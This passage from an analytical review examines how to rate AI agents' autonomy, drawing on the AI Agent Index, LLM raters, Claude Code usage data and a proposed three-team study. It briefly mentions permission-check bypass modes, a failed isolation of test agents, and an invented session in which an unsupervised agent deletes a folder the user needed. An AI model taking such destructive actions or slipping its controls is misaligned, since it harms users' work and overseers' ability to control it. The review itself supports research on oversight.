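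Breeze's L5 rating also describes only its most autonomous version, which is what the Index reports as a rule. HubSpot requires approval by default when someone creates an agent, so a cautious customer could keep a person involved throughout. ChatGPT Agent's lower maximum therefore doesn't prove that its users supervise it more closely than Breeze's customers supervise their agents.

ChatGPT Agent has by far the most published evaluation of the three. OpenAI tested it for jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round its safety training), invented facts, bias, prompt injection, and dangerous biological and cyber capabilities. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. SecureBio, an outside organisation, also ran tests. The entry lists tests of "autonomy" too, but these measure the agent's capability on research and software engineering tasks, such as fixing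 bugs and answering interview questions for engineers, rather than how reliably it stops at the checkout.

The Index's totals don't fully match each other or its product entries. The paper lists three products with documented third-party testing (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex), but the entries for ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code also describe outside testing. The paper counts four products with an agent-specific system card in one place and two in another. These small discrepancies don't change the conclusion that most developers publish no safety evaluation of the agent itself. But a product's entry is safer evidence than the summary for a decision about that product.

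### What a good entry holds

Staufer and colleagues print Claude Code's entry in full because it has no gaps. In a page or two, a reader can learn the following from the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* record:

- Claude Code can read and change files, run shell commands and use MCP tools.
- It ranges from L1 in plan mode to L4 with automatic approval.
- It asks before it runs shell commands, edits files or reads files outside the folder where it started.
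- The user can stop it at any time, and sees a summary of its reasoning and a list of the tasks it is working on.
- An optional sandbox restricts the files and network that shell commands can reach.

This is much more than an A2A card would contain, and it covers oversight as well as action space. An assessor could use it to decide what to test first. It also gives the reason for the level, so a reader who disagrees with L4 can see why the annotator chose it and change it.

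Some of the answers leave out important exceptions. The Claude Code entry states that the agent can write only to its starting folder and subfolders. That may be true of its file tools, but it isn't true of local MCP servers. The entry also omits the launch option that skips nearly all permission checks. These exceptions determine what the agent can damage, though it would be hard to fit every exception into a few lines, and a much longer entry would be harder to compare with the other 29.

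Claude Code's evaluation fields count as complete only under a loose reading of the Index's annotation guide. For risks, internal results, outside testing and benchmarks, the entry refers to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models Claude Code can use. The card is relevant because it has a section on misuse of agents and a test of attacks on tool use, but the guide excludes evaluations of a model alone from evaluations of the agent. Users can choose a different model, and the results may not carry over. Under a stricter reading, Claude Code might lose several of its eight completed safety fields, and the number of products with a safety evaluation of their own would fall from four to three.

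The entry is also going out of date. It describes Claude Code as read-only by default, with approval required for edits and commands, but a typical terminal session now starts in auto mode. Staufer and colleagues accept corrections through the website and archived the web pages that each entry cites. A reader can therefore compare the archived page with Anthropic's current documentation to see which of the entry's answers have changed.

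## Checking the scores against other raters and running agents

Raters can agree about an agent's autonomy and all be wrong about how it behaves. Suppose three raters read the code of a flight-booking agent, find an approval gate before payment, and rate the agent as closely supervised. If its users approve every payment without looking, the ratings are consistent but a poor measure of how much supervision the agent gets.

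Agreement shows whether another rater would give the same score. Predictive validity is whether the score forecasts something researchers measure separately, such as how often the agent buys a ticket nobody has checked. The AutoGen pilot and the AI Agent Index both measured some form of agreement, but neither tested predictive validity.

### Language models as raters

Rating thousands of agents would probably require language models to do most of the reading. In *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on papers, company reports and other documents about AI systems that find and fix security flaws.

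Their scale runs from A0 to A5, based on what work remains for a person. At A3, a system plans and runs a whole task, but a person prepares each target or helps when the system gets stuck. At A4, it completes the task on a given target without help, and at A5 it also chooses its own targets. These levels describe what a system has demonstrated, whereas L1 to L5 describe a design.

The review has 16 cells, one for each combination of four tasks and four degrees of public access. Two runs of the same model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored every cell. One started from notes that other agents had taken on the sources, and the other found its own evidence. In 83% of comparisons, the two runs agreed on whether a system had reached a level. Each run had to quote its sources, and a script checked the quotes, which catches invented quotes but can't show that a real quote supports the level.

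The 83% measures only how repeatable the process is, because two runs of the same model can make the same mistake. Yin (2026) argues in *Grading the Graders* that even a different language model is not an independent check, because its errors may have the same causes.

Other agents then resolved the differences between the runs, and two of the paper's authors scored the 16 cells. Their scores matched the pipeline's autonomy level in 10 cells, or 63%. With so few cells, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 82%.

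Later, the authors agreed with the pipeline on the highest level in 15 of the 16 cells. After the first comparison, they had written down scoring preferences that they hadn't fully stated before, including a rule about when weak evidence needs corroboration, and the pipeline had rescored everything under the new rules. They also reviewed the pipeline's answers this time instead of producing their own, so, like the AI Agent Index's second annotator, they may have accepted plausible answers that they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

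The clearer rules probably brought a real improvement, but the study can't show how much of the increase came from them. It also used the same 16 cells to refine the rules and test the result. The test would have been better if the authors had scored new cells under the revised rules before seeing the pipeline's answers. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of real coding-agent sessions, the second annotator likewise reviewed the first one's repository labels instead of labeling the repositories from scratch.

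*Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026) compared independent ratings of autonomy. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 read the titles and abstracts of 177 candidate papers for a survey of AI agents for social good, and classified each system's autonomy as advisory, decision-support, mixed, fully autonomous or not applicable. The two models agreed on 68% of the papers, less often than on the type of agent, its goal or how researchers had evaluated it. One author then labelled 50 of the papers without seeing the models' answers, and matched GPT-4o on 68% and Llama on 74%. The 50 included many papers on which the models had disagreed, so the author would probably have matched the models more often across all the papers.

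Nemkova and colleagues interpret the weak agreement on autonomy as a sign that the field describes it ambiguously. This is plausible, since an abstract may call a system autonomous without mentioning who approves its actions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found a similar pattern across 14 earlier text-classification studies, using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. In the studies where people agreed relatively well with one another, their average alpha was 0.61, and most models scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against people. In the other studies, people averaged 0.28 and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. So when human raters disagree about autonomy, rewriting the definitions may help more than switching to a better model.

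### What models do with a repository

Code gives a rater more to work with than an abstract, but the rater has to find the relevant parts. *Agentic Repository Mining* (Härtel, 2026) tested whether models could do this by comparing their answers with human labels from four earlier studies. Some models received a fixed selection of material, while others worked as agents and explored the repository with shell commands.

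| What the agents had to classify | Match with human labels |
|---|---|
| What a changed line in a bug-fixing commit does | 50–56% |
| Whether a review comment discusses a possible security flaw | 59–64% |
| The purpose of a commit | 89–90% |
| Whether a repository is a properly engineered project | 79–88% |

The last task is the closest to rating an agent's autonomy, because the answer depends on the whole repository. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched 82% of the human labels when it saw only the repository's name, 84% with the README and a list of files, and 88% in its best run as an agent. Its training data probably included many of these projects. A model rating a well-known agent framework could also rely on the project's reputation, so a correct rating wouldn't prove that the model had interpreted the code correctly. An assessor could test for this by hiding the project's name or using code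 written after the model was trained.

The models also rarely answered "unclear". The human label was "unclear" in 86 cases, and each of the three agents gave that answer in at most one of them. This would be a serious flaw in an autonomy rater, because repositories often lack the facts that decide the rating, such as what a credential allows. ACaM reports UNKNOWN when it can't resolve something, but a model that behaved like Härtel's would guess. Requiring the model to cite a line of code for each answer, and recording "unknown" when it can't, should help.

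A mismatch with a human label doesn't always mean the model is wrong. Härtel examined 100 disagreements and judged that 37 human labels needed changing, often because the original annotators had seen less context. In another 40, the definition allowed more than one answer. Only 17 were clear mistakes by the models, although this depends on Härtel's own judgement. The models in the study are also well behind current ones, which may do better.

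### How people use Claude Code

Even a perfect rating of the code would not show how long an agent works before a person steps in. Anthropic can measure this for Claude Code because it can follow whole sessions. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, so new users may have changed the mix of sessions.

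Turn length is only a rough measure of autonomy. A faster model can do the same work in less time, and slow tests can make a turn longer without the agent deciding anything.

Experienced users approved everything automatically about twice as often as newcomers, but this doesn't prove that experience made them more trusting. Those who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to delegate from the start, while more cautious users may have left. Experienced users also interrupt more. Anthropic suggests this is because new users review each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

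Claude initiated many of the pauses itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. About 35% of the times Claude stopped itself, it did so to let the user choose between approaches, and 11% of the time it did so to request approval or confirmation. An assessor who listed every approval gate in the code would therefore miss most of the times Claude returned control to the user.

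Anthropic's follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), covers about 400,000 sessions and counts actions instead of minutes. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average. The typical number was five for users whom a classifier rated as novices at the task and 12 for those it rated as experts.

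Much of the gap between experts and novices seems to come from other differences between their sessions. After accounting for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, Anthropic found 9% more actions per prompt for each step up its five-point expertise scale. If that compounds over four steps, experts get about 41% more actions per prompt than novices, compared with 140% more in the raw figures.

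In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Users approved 97% of the prompts that did appear, so counting approval prompts overstates how often people change what the agent does. The high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most of the individual requests were probably harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, so they were more willing to object to a plan than to a single action.

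Anthropic began making auto mode the default on 14 August. Users now have to opt out of automatic approval instead of opting in, so a rise in its use after August could reflect Anthropic's choice of default as much as users' growing trust.

These figures cover one company's product, used mostly for programming, and outsiders can't check them against the private sessions. Anthropic also published the August figures to justify the new default. Still, they show variation that an assessor can't see in the source code. On the same day, the same version of Claude Code can work for 45 seconds for one person and 45 minutes for another. The code contains the approval modes and step limits, but the task, the model's questions and the user's habits determine when a turn ends.

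### The same code with another model or user

Suppose a coding assistant must ask its user before every edit and command. It gets "lower" for human involvement under the AutoGen rubric, which defines that rating as always consulting the user. Three sessions then use the same code to repair a failing test. The figures are invented.

| | Weaker model, careful user | Stronger model, careful user | Stronger model, user who approves everything |
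|---|---|---|---|
| Static rating | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Questions from the agent | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Actions the agent requests | 8 | 40 | 40 |
| Requests the user reads | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Requests the user refuses | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Outcome | The user finishes the repair | The agent repairs the test | The agent repairs the test and deletes a folder the user needed |

With the weaker model, the agent soon gets stuck and the user takes over. The stronger model completes the repair, but one of its 40 requests is to delete a folder. The careful user refuses. The other user doesn't notice the request, so the agent in this third session is effectively unsupervised, although its static rating is the same as in the first.

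Simple run-time records, such as approval counts, could also be misleading about human oversight. The agent in the third session was the least supervised, but that session has the most approvals, with 40 compared with 39 in the second and six in the first.

A stronger model doesn't necessarily make an agent more independent. An agent with a stronger model might detect that a request is ambiguous and ask a question that one with a weaker model wouldn't. Anthropic also found that the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, without the sudden jumps we would expect if autonomy depended only on the model's capability. The usage data therefore give better support for the user's effect on autonomy than for the model's.

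### Scores that describe what a design allows

Someone who uses static scores could reply that none of this makes them wrong, because they describe what a design allows, which is how Feng and colleagues define autonomy. On this view, the coding assistant deserves the same rating in all three sessions because the user had the same chance to refuse each time.

This is a good reply when a buyer is comparing products or a developer is choosing a default, because an approval gate that many users ignore still protects those who read the requests. But it also means the score can only support claims about an agent's design, such as "this agent must wait for approval before it edits a file." Agreement among raters on that claim doesn't establish that people closely supervise the agent when they use it.

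Cihon and colleagues propose code inspection as a substitute for run-time evaluation. A score that describes only the design can replace only tests of that design, such as whether the agent waits at its gates, and not a study of how independently the agent works for its users.

The two claims need different tests. A single unapproved edit disproves the claim that the code makes the agent wait for approval before every edit. To test whether the score predicts supervision, researchers have to check whether agents with higher scores usually act with less human involvement, so one exception hardly matters. Restrictions that are part of a system's design can also fail in practice, as the isolation of OpenAI's test agents did in July 2026.

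### How to compare code, documents and behaviour

No published study appears to have rated the autonomy of the same agents from all three of their code, their documentation and their behavior while running. The closest work is about quality rather than autonomy. *AgentSWE* (2026) graded agents' source code without running it and compared the grades with the agents' results on held-out tests.

In *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA compared documents with behaviour directly. An agent skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when it needs them. The researchers scored skills with about 50 fixed rules and, separately, with a language model. They then ran agents on the same tasks with and without each skill to measure how much it helped.

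For the 62 skills with both kinds of data, the rank correlation between score and benefit was −0.02 for the fixed rules and −0.03 for the language model. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores ranked the skills perfectly by benefit, and 0 would mean they gave no useful ranking. The 95% intervals ran from about −0.27 to 0.23, so a weak relationship is still possible. The rule-based scores also varied little across the larger collection of 145 skills, which makes a relationship harder to detect.

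This is a reason not to assume that document scores predict behaviour, but it may not apply to autonomy. Whether an agent has to wait before making a payment is more definite than whether its instructions are helpful, so code might predict it much better.

A direct test of the scores could use 40 agents with open code and public documents. The AI Agent Index has only seven products with an open-source framework or harness, so most of the agents would have to come from elsewhere. The sample should range from closely supervised to almost independent agents, because similar agents would show little about whether the scores distinguish levels of autonomy. The researchers would fix each agent's version, settings and permissions, and save its documents on the same day. Three teams would then work without seeing one another's results.

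| Team | What it uses | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Source code, settings and default values | Whether each consequential action has to wait for a person, and what happens if nobody answers |
| Documents | Manuals, websites, agent cards and tool descriptions | The same answers, with "unknown" where the documents don't cover them |
| Run-time | The working agent, with test accounts and fake payments | Whether the agent waited each time it reached such an action, and how much it did without a person |

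At least two people on the code and documents teams should rate every agent separately before discussing their answers. Both teams should submit their predictions before anyone sees the results of the runs.

The run-time team would give every agent the same ten tasks, with two models and three kinds of user: one who reads each request, one who approves everything and one who never answers. With three attempts at each task under each condition, the full test would take 7,200 runs. Kevin and colleagues show why the team has to control for the model. When they kept the Codex harness but switched to a stronger model, the agent did much better without the skills, and adding the skills helped less.

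An agent's capability could still distort the results. An agent that never finds the checkout page hasn't shown that it would wait before paying. The researchers should judge its approval behaviour only in runs where it reaches the payment step, and report how often it got there. They should also distinguish approval requests that a person read from those that a script approved.

They could then check how often each team correctly predicted that an agent would wait, and whether agents rated as more autonomous did more without a person. With forty agents, the second check would be rough, since a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.7. Extra runs would improve the measurement of each agent, but narrowing that interval much would require more agents.

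The pattern of errors would also help identify their cause. If the code team predicted the pauses correctly and the documents team didn't, the documents were probably incomplete or wrong. If both teams correctly predicted the pauses but not how much the agents did unsupervised, the cause would more likely be the model or the user, and the controlled runs could show which.

Scripted users can't show how often real people behave like them. To measure that, the researchers would need session records from volunteers who use the same agents for their own work. Ideally, the records would cover several months, so the researchers could see whether the same person approves more as they gain experience.
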